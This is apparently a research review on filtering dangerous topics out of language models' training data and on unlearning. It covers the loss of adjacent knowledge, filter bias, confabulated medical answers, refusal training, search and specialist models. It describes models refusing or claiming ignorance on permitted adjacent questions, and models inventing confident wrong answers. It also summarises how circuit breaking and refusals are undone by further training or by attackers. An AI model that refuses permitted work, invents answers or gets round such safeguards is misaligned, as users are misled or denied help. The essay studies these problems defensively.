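|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| Strong: word list throughout | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
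| Weak: classifier added in the last stage | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |

The strong filter lowered the general average by about half a point and MMLU by 1.7 points. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a story, and there's no obvious reason why removing virology should help with that. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on LAMBADA, almost five points more than in the table, so differences of this size may mean little. Another sign of noise is that the model with the classifier in both stages lost less text than the weakly filtered model but scored a point lower on MMLU.

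These averages could hide a large loss in biology. Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are biological. If all subjects counted equally, a 24-point fall in each of those four, with no change elsewhere, would lower the total by only 1.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues recognised this problem and treated MMLU's high-school and college biology questions as a separate measure of harmless knowledge that a developer would want to keep. However, their conclusion that there was "no apparent net degradation" applies to non-biological abilities, so it is less reassuring for someone who asks about antibiotics than for someone who asks about history or law.

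### Why the replacement text matters

A developer who removes documents from the training data has to decide what to replace them with. In the last stage of O'Brien and colleagues' training, academic papers supplied about 23% of the tokens and were also the largest source of removed documents. If they had replaced those documents with ordinary web pages, the model would have been trained on less science of every kind. It might then have done worse on physics or chemistry, and a tester could have blamed the missing virology when the cause was the change in the mix of sources.

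Under the weak filter, documents that the classifier had cleared replaced the removed ones. They kept up the amount of science in the training data and gave the model extra text on the subjects closest to the removed topic, such as immunology and vaccines, where users would otherwise lose the most. This may partly explain why the weakly filtered model scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the strongly filtered one, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

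This remedy needs a supply of suitable text. Chen and colleagues had more than they needed, but a developer who already trains on nearly all the good scientific writing available would have little left to add. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that removing so much data may change a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests don't detect.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is on the topic. Rathi and Radford's document classifier labelled 18% of their documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing those documents would therefore discard about as much non-medical text as medical text. Many of the remaining documents would still contain a few medical sentences.

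Their alternative was to filter individual tokens. A classifier estimates whether each token is medical from the text on both sides of it, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The developer can then apply *loss masking*, in which the model still reads the medical tokens but training does not adjust its parameters to predict them. This keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something from the medical words it reads. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word, but this leaves gaps in sentences.

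To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with 521 million parameters, varying the cut-offs so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They then measured how well each model predicted medical papers and biology papers, using biology to test adjacent knowledge because it is the harmless subject closest to medicine. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more biology than document filtering, so a developer could use it to remove more medicine without losing more biology.

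The largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern on exams. Token filtering led to lower scores than document filtering on two of the three medical exams and equivalent scores on the other subjects. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

Rathi and Radford also measured the loss of medical knowledge in terms of computing power. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

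More precise filtering reduces the loss of adjacent knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. When Rathi and Radford made the token filter more aggressive, performance fell on non-medical text as well as medical text. They also found that randomly changing even a small share of the classifier's labels made filtering considerably less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the cut-off to catch nearly everything medical, then training a larger model to recover the harmless knowledge from the remaining text. That takes more computing power, and a developer without it has to accept a worse model.

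### Choosing what to unlearn

Unlearning raises the same problem after training. The developer has to supply examples to forget, and most research assumes that somebody has already chosen them. Jha and colleagues studied how to choose them when the request is to stop a model from reproducing particular songs or books. They collected 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books, and for each model they picked 50 works that it could partly recite. They searched training text for matching passages, had the model unlearn what they found, and counted how many passages it could still continue.

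The unlearning affected other works about as much as the works requested for removal. With one common search method, the number of passages that six models could recite fell by an average of 21% for those works and 23% for all the others. The results varied widely by model. When Jha and colleagues ran the same search on a different collection of text, Llama 3.1 8B lost 17% of the passages from the requested works and 54% of the rest.

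They then skipped the search and had the models unlearn the exact passages that the test would use. This removed almost all of the requested text, but it also suppressed other works and lowered some models' general abilities. So a poor search was not the only cause of the collateral damage, because the method changes what the model knows about similar text even when the developer knows exactly which words to remove.

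Reciting a lyric is different from knowing a fact, and the searches hardly affected what models knew about the songs and books. With the first search method, the average score on factual questions about them fell by 1.1 percentage points. The average over six general tests fell by half a point, although one model lost 11 points on a maths test. Songs should be an easy case, though, because their words are known in advance. A developer would probably not be able to choose examples for virology more cleanly.

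### Whose writing a word list removes

A list of forbidden words also removes text unevenly across groups of people. The evidence comes mainly from filters for offensive language, which developers used long before they worried about weapons. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used collection of web text whose makers had removed pages containing words on a blocklist. They found that filtering was associated with a loss of terms describing groups vulnerable to discrimination. Xu and colleagues warned the same year that making language models less toxic risked marginalising minority voices. People may use a word about themselves that others use as an insult, and a word list filters out both uses.

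Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) updated this work in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They reviewed 55 technical papers, mostly reports on language models, then ran seven filters on samples of web pages collected in August 2024. Software found the names of people in the text and sorted them by gender and by Western or "post-colonial" origin, using a database of 10.8 million people. The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women, compared with 2.3% for Western men. For people of post-colonial origin, it removed 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men.

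With that list, women lost more than men, but people of post-colonial origin lost less than Western people. A second list, of hate-speech terms, removed the most from post-colonial women (0.9%, compared with 0.4% for Western men). Filters that keep only text resembling a set of approved pages affected men more. One removed 45% of the text naming Western men and 33% of that naming Western women. Which group loses most depends on the filter, so a developer can't know without checking.

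Outsiders can rarely check for these losses. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent model reports describe their filters only in general terms, and that the reports for ten of the models they catalogued, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention a filter. They name the open model OLMo as an exception because its developers tested their toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

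A list of technical terms, such as the names of nerve agents and viruses, can have a similar effect to a list of insults. O'Brien and colleagues' list includes the Asian tiger mosquito and the virus family that contains Ebola. Their filter removed a popular article on deadly viruses that discussed the outbreak in West Africa. Such a list would probably remove a larger share of health reporting from countries where these diseases are common than from elsewhere, and people there may have fewer other places to ask.

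### How much a capable model would lose

Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that ordinary users lose very little when a dangerous topic is removed. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on harmless tasks, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered the average score on general tests by half a point, and Rathi and Radford's token filters slightly lowered biology scores.

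But these models had little knowledge to lose. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only about 20 points above chance on MMLU. If a model never learned which antibiotics work together, filtering can't make it worse at explaining that. A leading assistant has far more knowledge of the subjects that border on virology, so the same filter could remove more of it.

A capable model may also need a much broader filter. It may learn from fewer examples, which would make the documents that the filter misses matter more. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility for models much larger than theirs. The developer would then have to raise recall, and in the invented example above, catching the last two documents meant losing 148 harmless ones. A capable model is also better at inferring the removed facts from what remains. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove harmless facts on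 purpose, and could end up removing the high-school chemistry that Bogen and colleagues had in mind. If this is right, existing filters seem to remove little useful knowledge partly because they would leave a more capable model with much of the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove.

This is mostly an argument so far, and the available measurements are evidence against it. Across Rathi and Radford's models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as the models grew. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced a model almost four times larger than the biggest of these to guessing on the threat questions when the options were hidden. Larger models also recovered more harmless knowledge after aggressive filtering, presumably because harmless facts recur in the remaining text. The same would apply to dangerous facts that recur in harmless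 documents.

How much useful knowledge is lost depends on what the developer wants the model not to know. A model can't work out by reasoning which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, and few documents contain the answer. A narrow filter might therefore keep such details even from a very capable model, with little loss to other users. But a model can learn how viruses infect people and spread by combining information from textbooks, news reports and public-health advice. To remove that understanding, a developer would have to remove much of the text that teaches the model about flu jabs.

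## How a model answers about a topic it never learned

A model that never learned medicine still replies when someone asks about a flu jab. The best evidence on such replies comes from Rathi and Radford, who put common health questions to models trained without medical text. The most thoroughly filtered models were hardly ever right, and none of the published samples included an acknowledgment that the model didn't know the answer.

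### Testing the models on health questions

Rathi and Radford trained each of their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, as a chat assistant on about 460,000 example conversations. The models then answered questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of medical questions that the public often searches for. For comparison, they also answered about 3,000 questions from Alpaca, a set of general instructions from which the researchers had removed anything medical.

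Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable language model, graded each reply on three yes-or-no questions. A reply was *correct* if what it said was true, even if it didn't answer the question. It was *relevant* if it made any attempt to address the question, and *coherent* if it read like fluent English, even if it made no logical sense.

These are lenient standards, but token filtering still made the replies about four times less coherent and relevant, and ten times less correct, than an unfiltered model's. The chart's caption gives a factor of three for coherence and relevance and up to 20 for correctness, so the figures are rough. If they are ratios of "yes" grades, as they appear to be, a tenfold drop means at most one reply in ten was correct, since the unfiltered model can't have scored above 100%. Probably even fewer replies were useful. For example, one model answered a question about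 diabetic eye damage with advice on diet and exercise, which could count as correct without being much help.

On the Alpaca questions, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one, though each method had only one training run. Filtering out whole documents damaged the health answers less than filtering tokens did, presumably because many medical sentences remained in other documents.

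The table summarises the replies to five randomly chosen health questions. During training, the masking model received medical words as input but did not learn to predict them, while the removal model received placeholders in their place.

| Question | Unfiltered | Document filtering | Token masking | Token removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do adults usually get botulism? | From contaminated food | From salmonella and other germs in raw meat or eggs, among other causes | From bullying, peer pressure and social media | From cell division |
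| Can lung cancer be cured? | Yes | Yes, with chemotherapy, radiation and surgery | No clear answer; lung cancer is the main cause of lung cancer | Yes, by cleaning the lung and keeping it out of the sun |
| How do you tell a cold from Covid? | A cold starts with a sore throat and runny nose | A cold is below 40°F and Covid is below 70°F | Both involve temperatures below 0°C | Both are a lack of heat |
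| Can diabetic retinopathy be corrected? | Yes, with laser surgery or injections | No clear answer; it is a rare disorder of the pancreas | Eat well and exercise | Yes, with therapy; later, no |
| What is the treatment for an arterial thrombus (a blood clot)? | Blood thinners or surgery | Blood thinners and physical therapy | Medication for an infection of the heart and liver | Blood pressure relief and monitoring |

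The unfiltered model's answers are broadly right. The document-filtered model does fairly well on lung cancer and blood clots, but its answer on botulism may be the most dangerous in the table. It names real bacteria and foods, so a reader has little reason to doubt it. Someone who followed its advice to avoid raw meat and eggs could still be poisoned by badly preserved vegetables. By contrast, hardly anyone would act on the claim that social media causes botulism. A model with some knowledge left can therefore get better grades and still mislead more people.

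All these models are tiny compared with those behind popular assistants. A larger model with the same gap would presumably produce less nonsense, but its wrong answers would be more convincing. The test probably overstates how often an assistant without knowledge of a topic would be incoherent, and may understate how often users would believe its answers.

### How the answers go wrong

Sometimes the model's answer is made up. Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage that is common among people with diabetes. The document-filtered model's answer described it as a rare condition in which the pancreas can't make enough insulin, affecting about 1 in 1,000 people. The model had evidently learned to associate "diabetic" with "pancreas" and "insulin", and it filled in the rest in the usual style of a medical description. The false figure makes the reply easier to believe because it is precise.

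Other replies drift to a different subject. The filters left in the everyday meaning of "cold", so all three filtered models compared a cold with Covid in terms of temperature. The removal model treated retinopathy as a matter for psychotherapy, probably because the filter had left in text about psychology. It then offered an unrequested revision of the user's text. Drift is obvious in these examples but would be harder to notice between closely related subjects. A model without nerve-agent chemistry might answer a question about cleaning up a nerve agent with instructions for a pesticide.

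Some replies are garbled. One model's reply gave a red eye as a possible cause of a red eye, and another called bone cysts a type of bacteria, then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models can produce medical words when a question supplies them, but "almost always fail to use them correctly". Garbled text is useless, but the user can at least see that something is wrong.

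A model that never learned a topic can also answer a question without warning of a danger it involves. In the published samples, which stop after the first 128 tokens of each reply, only the unfiltered model's output included a warning that botulism can be life-threatening. The problem is probably worse when the user doesn't know about the danger. Suppose someone asks for a recipe for garlic in olive oil and plans to keep the jar in a cupboard. Garlic stored in oil at room temperature can cause botulism, and good recipes include a warning. A token filter for medicine would probably remove the warning from such recipes and leave the ingredients, so the model would learn to give the recipe without it. This is an inference, because the test used only questions that were openly about health.

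The best reply from a model that never learned a topic is a plain statement that it doesn't know, which doesn't help the user but doesn't mislead them. None of the 15 sample replies from filtered models included such a statement, and only one included a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider.

### Why a model has to learn to say it doesn't know

On the web, an answer usually follows a question about botulism, so pretraining teaches a model to answer. Chat training strengthens the habit if nearly every example shows the assistant answering. Filtering removes the facts the model needs to answer correctly, but adds nothing to make "I don't know" a likely reply.

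The filtered models did contain a signal that could have prompted such a reply. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell medical tokens from other tokens using a model's internal activity. The probe did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. A model can therefore represent a question as medical and still invent an answer. Further training has to connect that signal to a suitable reply.

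Recognising a medical question is easier than recognising one that the model can't answer. If a model knows no medicine, recognising the topic is enough, because it can't answer any medical question. But the document-filtered model was roughly right about blood clots and badly wrong about retinopathy. If it admitted ignorance on every medical question, users would lose its remaining good answers, so it would need some idea of how likely each answer was to be right.

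Whether guessing pays depends on how the developer scores answers in training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *w* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − w × (1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *w* points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If *p* is the model's chance of being right, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than *w* ÷ (1 + *w*). If *w* is 0, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. If *w* is 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if *w* is 3, more than 75% sure. Ordinary multiple-choice exams don't deduct points for wrong answers, so a developer who chooses between versions of a model by their exam scores will tend to favour the one that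 guesses.

The choice of unlearning method also affects what the model says afterwards. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026) describe several common methods in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*. Some only make the model worse at producing the unwanted text, without specifying what it should say instead. Another, preference optimisation, trains the model to answer questions about the topic with neutral replies such as "I don't know".

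The neutral reply is better for users, but it can be untrue. Anjarlekar and Pombra say preference optimisation forgets less aggressively than a related method that directly penalises the unwanted answers. A model trained with preference optimisation may still have the knowledge, in which case "I don't know" is really a refusal, so a tester can't take the reply as proof that the topic is gone.

### Does a model need to know a subject to handle it well?

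Developers often filter the training data and then train the model to behave safely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out sexual content and personal information before a separate stage of safety training. If filtering made the later training less effective, the developer would lose some control over the model's behaviour, in addition to the knowledge that was filtered out. Studies of toxic text, such as insults, threats and attacks on groups of people, suggest this can happen.

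Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text from which they had removed documents that a classifier rated as toxic. The stricter the filter, the less toxic text the models produced, but the worse they were at identifying it, even though the researchers had trained every model on that task. The models that identified toxic text best were trained on web text from which the researchers had removed the *least* toxic documents. The researchers did not train any of the models to refuse requests, so the results show only that removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising it, which is one ability that good behaviour may require.

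Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour more directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. Because the amount of clean text was fixed, a shortage of it couldn't explain any differences between the models.

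The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. They prompted the models to be respectful, trained them on example answers, or trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table shows toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on one set of prompts.

| Method | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
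|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained partly on 4chan started out more toxic than the model trained on clean data but ended up less toxic with every method. The benefit ranged from under two points with example answers to 20 with weak steering. With strong steering, prompts designed to force out harmful answers also succeeded less often, 38.5% of the time compared with 46% for the model trained on clean data. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

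Li and colleagues explain this by the way models represent concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and a model has more concepts than it has independent directions, so some of them overlap. The researchers measure the overlap, or *entanglement*, of concept *i* as:

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

Here, v(i) is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction. The result is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a rare pattern was more entangled than the rest, but became less so as the researchers added examples of it. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity may overlap with the direction for something harmless, in which case pushing the model away from one also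 disturbs the other.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refusals last through further training. The researchers used software to rate web text for safety, then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. After training that included examples of refusals, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then trained them on school maths problems, which can accidentally weaken refusals. Afterwards, a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%.

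Maini and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse because it had never seen unsafe material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. The narrower range of text might also have contributed. The researchers found that the model almost never complied before the maths training, so its problem was keeping the habit of refusing.

They got better results by rewriting unsafe text than by removing it. For instance, they turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Adding such rewritten text to the safest text reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues that refuse harmful requests brought it down to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons brought it down to 20.0%. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues instead kept the toxic text and labelled it (*Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, 2023). This reduced the probability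 of toxic output by up to 61% and made the models slightly better at detecting bias. These methods are less suitable for dangerous facts. Rewriting can remove the cruelty from an account of a lynching while keeping the history, but a recipe for a nerve agent is still dangerous if the new version keeps the chemistry.

### Why ignorance made refusal easier to teach

Rathi and Radford expected a similar problem with medicine but found something different. They trained the same chat models to refuse health questions in a single sentence while answering Alpaca questions normally, then tested them on questions from both sets that had not appeared in this training. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which replies were refusals, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

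The removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more general questions. The masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, so only removal, of the two kinds of token filtering, improved on the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly because it refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

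They attribute this to the models learning to separate words that were in their training data from words that weren't. "Botulism" alone is almost enough to identify a medical question, and a model that has rarely seen the word in training can treat its unfamiliarity as a sign to refuse. Toxicity is different because an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words. "They should all go back where they came from" is harmless if it's about lost parcels and hostile if it's about immigrants, and a model needs examples to learn the difference.

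This explanation fits the removal model's better performance than the masking model, since only the masking model had read the medical words in pretraining. It may also explain why the document-filtered model had trouble. Medical words were scattered through the remaining documents, so they were neither properly learned nor clearly unfamiliar.

Rathi and Radford also trained probes on their smallest models to distinguish neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. The token-filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, although all the models were about equally good at telling either kind of paper from non-medical text. So a token-filtered model may learn to refuse all medical questions, but it would struggle to handle questions about strokes differently from questions about sore throats.

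The difference between a tone and a body of facts therefore explains much of the disagreement, though probably not all of it. The unsafe material in the study by Maini and colleagues included hacking, fraud and physical harm, which involve facts as well as tone. They also measured how often a model complied, so a model that gave useless instructions for a crime could still count as unsafe. The problem they found appeared only after further training on maths, and Rathi and Radford do not report testing refusals after such training. The removal model might stop refusing just as easily.

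A developer can probably train a model that lacks knowledge of a topic to give the same response to every question about it. This may be enough for questions about producing nerve agents, but a good response to a medical question depends on whether the person is curious, worried or in immediate danger, and the model needs to know some medicine to tell which.

### What a developer can do about the gap

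The same kind of training can teach a model to tell users about the gap. The developer would collect questions about the removed topic, pair each one with a short statement that the assistant was not trained on it, and mix these pairs with ordinary questions and answers. Rathi and Radford did not test this, but it should be about as easy to train as the refusals in their experiment.

The wording matters because a refusal suggests that the request was improper and that the user might get an answer by explaining it. The nurse with the overdose patient should find out immediately that explaining won't help. The statement should also cover only the part of a task that the model can't do. For instance, when the model corrects the grammar of a discharge letter, it should add that it hasn't checked the doses.

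The statement should then send people to a better source, such as a pharmacist, a poisons helpline or an official website. Letting the model decide which questions are urgent would be risky, because the token-filtered models were bad at distinguishing one part of medicine from another. Those models had only 61 million parameters, and larger ones might do better, but it is safer to have medical staff write a fixed message that includes emergency advice. People with trivial questions will then see some unnecessary warnings. A fixed message won't help the person with the garlic oil unless the model connects the recipe with health, so the training examples should include questions in which the danger is hidden.

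Finally, the developer has to check that the model doesn't give the statement in reply to questions it could answer. This can happen even with unrelated questions, as it did with the document-filtered model. Rathi and Radford removed medical questions from the Alpaca set but report no separate refusal test on subjects close to medicine, such as nutrition or pet care, where confusion seems most likely.

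If an assistant wrongly claims ignorance of other topics, even rarely, this can affect more people than its admissions about the removed topic. Suppose the imaginary assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a day, including 100 about nerve agents and 10,000 about adjacent subjects such as pesticides. If it admits ignorance in 90% of the nerve-agent conversations, 2% of the adjacent ones and 0.1% of the rest, it makes 90 appropriate admissions, 200 needless ones on adjacent subjects and about 990 needless ones on everything else. Only about 7% of the admissions would be in conversations about nerve agents.

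If a model needlessly says it doesn't know the answer to 0.1% of general questions, a test with 1,000 of them would probably miss the problem, since it would produce only about one such reply. The developer needs many thousands of general questions, as well as separate batches for each adjacent subject. If the model also does this on adjacent subjects, the obvious remedy is to add more questions on those subjects, with full answers, to the training examples. The developer then has to test the removed topic again, because the model may have gone back to inventing answers about it.

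## Giving the knowledge back through search, separate models or removable parts

An assistant that never learned about flu jabs could look them up. A developer could also keep a second model that has the knowledge, or train one model to store the knowledge in parameters that the developer can switch off. Each option restores some of the lost answers for some users, along with some of the risk.

### What search restores

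O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use biology they had never learned. They took 1,000 abstracts from the papers that defined the removed topic and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions had to be answerable by an expert without help, hard for a non-expert without the abstract, and trivial for anyone who had it. The models answered with the abstract ("open-book") and without it ("closed-book"). The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

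Search therefore helps the person asking about flu jabs, but it also helps someone who wants to make flu deadlier, because the assistant uses the same ability to work from a passage of text in both cases. Measuring how much users get back would require testing the assistant with search switched on. In the earlier invented example, users lost 37,500 good answers a day when medicine was removed. If search raised the share of satisfactory answers from 10% to 60%, the loss would fall to 12,500 a day.

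The open-book test probably overstates what search restores. It gave the model the right abstract and asked a question designed to be easy for anyone who had read it. A real assistant has to write a search query, choose between the results, and notice when a page is outdated or wrong. Doing that well takes background knowledge, so a model that thinks Covid is a kind of low temperature would struggle to judge between two web pages that disagree about it.

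Search also can't help when nothing prompts the assistant to search. If someone asks for a garlic-in-oil recipe without mentioning botulism, the assistant will learn of the danger only if the recipe it finds includes a warning. Similarly, an assistant with no knowledge of pharmacology has no reason to look up the wrong dose in the discharge letter, because the sentence containing it is grammatical.

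A developer can also try to stop a model from using retrieved text on the topic. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it processes such text. The treated models resisted answering even when given an abstract that contained the answer. Legitimate users lose more from this than from filtering, because a pharmacist who pastes in a data sheet may still get no useful answer. Circuit breaking was also easily undone. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon made it ineffective, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who trained the model on the topic and also gave it the abstract.

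### Does search make removal pointless?

Some people conclude from this that removing a topic from an assistant with search is a waste of effort. The argument goes like this:

1. The assistant can search the web and use what it finds.
2. The dangerous information is on the web, so a model that never learned it can still find it and pass it on.
3. The developer therefore needs a safeguard that stops the assistant from misusing retrieved text, such as trained refusal or a safeguard classifier.
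4. A safeguard that works on retrieved text would work just as well on knowledge the model had learned in training.
5. If the safeguard works, removal is unnecessary. If the safeguard fails, removal doesn't help, because the user can get the information through search.

So removal adds nothing, and users lose good answers for no benefit.

The open-book test supports premise 1. Premise 5 is weaker because it assumes a safeguard either always works or never does, while real safeguards fail some of the time. Suppose a classifier misses 10 dangerous requests out of 1,000. If the model learned the topic, all ten users get their answer. If it has to search, and search finds what is needed in three cases out of ten, only three do. This assumes the two failures are independent, which is plausible because the phrasing that gets a request past a classifier doesn't affect whether the needed paper is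 on the web. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that combining circuit breaking with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either alone.

Premise 2 holds only for some information. Other information is behind paywalls, scattered across dozens of papers, or known only to people who have done the work. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that where a search tool would be enough, an attacker could use it directly, so the model probably adds little. This may understate the model's contribution, since an assistant can also explain a paper and suggest why an experiment failed. Still, removing information that is easy to find tends to add little safety and take little from users, because search gives it back to everyone. The harder the information is to find, the more removal tends to improve safety and the more the specialists who need it tend to lose.

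Premise 4 also has a problem. Retrieved text passes through the developer's systems before the model uses it, so a classifier can check the query and the document, and the developer can block entire websites. Learned knowledge becomes visible only in the answer, so a developer might reasonably expect to control retrieved knowledge better.

For open-weight models, the argument fails at premise 3 because the developer can't rely on safeguards around the model. Anyone who downloads the model can attach a search tool, but removal at least takes away knowledge that search can't find. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed substantial resistance to further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed topic, an attack that took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, also describes filtering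 as a promising way to make open-weight models resist tampering, but warns about expense, filtering errors and damage to data quality.

A developer may be able to strengthen this protection. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on text without medicine and, at intervals during training, made them worse at predicting medical text. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore normal performance as after filtering alone. But the protection isn't reliable for every kind of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) concludes that, in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, the effects of filtering can be reversed with fairly few resources, so other safeguards are needed, such as controls on access to models or data.

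The argument therefore seems right when a hosted assistant has good search and anyone can look up the topic. It is much less convincing for hard-to-find details, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models.

### A second model for specialists

A developer could instead keep two models. It would pretrain a base model on filtered data and make a copy. The original would go through normal post-training and become the general assistant. The copy would first continue pretraining on the documents the filter removed, then go through the same post-training. Only registered specialists, such as biologists, could use this second model. This differs from programmes that give vetted users the same model with fewer safeguards, because the public's model never has the knowledge.

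In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call this approach model branching and compare it with training every version from scratch. The five versions of their 800-million-parameter model were a general one and four that each added one of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Training the versions separately took five times the computing power of one ordinary run. Branching took no more than one ordinary run, because the versions shared most of their training, and it performed about as well.

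The developer still has to run every version, which is wasteful when one has few users. Developers can instead use one shared base model with a small set of add-on parameters for each specialism. This worked well for one specialism at a time, but performance generally fell when Roland and colleagues switched on several add-ons together.

The specialists' model may also be worse than one that learned the topic normally. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn less from text introduced only after pretraining. Roland and colleagues saw little sign of this, but their four specialisms together had only 1% as much text as the general data, and they caution that the result may not hold with more specialist text.

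If only specialists can have the knowledge back, somebody has to decide who counts as a specialist. The developer must check credentials and watch for borrowed or stolen accounts, and will still turn away people with good reasons to ask. They might include a journalist checking a claim about a chemical attack, a retired vet, or a researcher at an institute the developer's staff have never heard of.

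Registration also does little for people who lose adjacent knowledge. In the nerve-agent example, users lost 60 good answers a day on the topic itself and 200 on adjacent subjects. Suppose people who register would have received 70% of the lost on-topic answers, because most people who ask about the topic are chemists, but only 5% of the adjacent ones. Even if the specialists' model is as good as an unfiltered one, it restores 60 × 0.70 + 200 × 0.05 = 52 of the 260 lost answers, or a fifth. The share would be even smaller for medicine, since people with everyday questions, such as how to treat dry lips, usually have no credential to register with.

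O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper variant for hosted models. The developer keeps one model that lacks the topic and gives it access to a restricted collection of dual-use documents only when it is responding to a trusted user. This still requires identity checks but no second model, and the developer can add or withdraw a document at any time. Trusted users would get the kind of answers that search gives, with the same gaps in background knowledge. The arrangement suits experts better than it would suit the public, because experts are better able to notice those gaps.

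### How to confine a topic to removable parameters

Researchers have also tried to get both versions of a model out of one training run. They steer what the model learns about a topic into a small group of parameters, which the developer can later switch off for the public and leave on for specialists. Shilov and colleagues did this with biology, in a model with 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia. Their method works as follows:

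1. Before training, reserve a small part of every layer for biology. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which relate the words in a passage to each other, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which do much of the remaining processing.
2. Sort the text into three groups: biology, text that is confidently about something else, and unlabelled text. Most of the non-biology articles went into the unlabelled group.
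3. On biology text, let the whole model make predictions, but adjust only the reserved parameters.
4. On text that is confidently about something else, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
5. On unlabelled text, train the whole model in the usual way.
6. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

The unlabelled text in step 5 will contain some biology, but once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, they also absorb most of what the model learns from it. The researchers measured this by removing Spanish from a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. With this method, the model retained about as much Spanish after the removal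 as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the amount the labels had missed.

Shilov and colleagues expressed each loss in the Wikipedia models as an equivalent reduction in training computing power. A loss of 38% means the model predicts that kind of text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 38% less computing power. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, and the broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

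| Text | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Removable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% loss | 96% loss | 99% loss |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% loss | 67% loss | 38% loss |
| Culture, geography, history | 10% gain | 15% gain | 5% loss |

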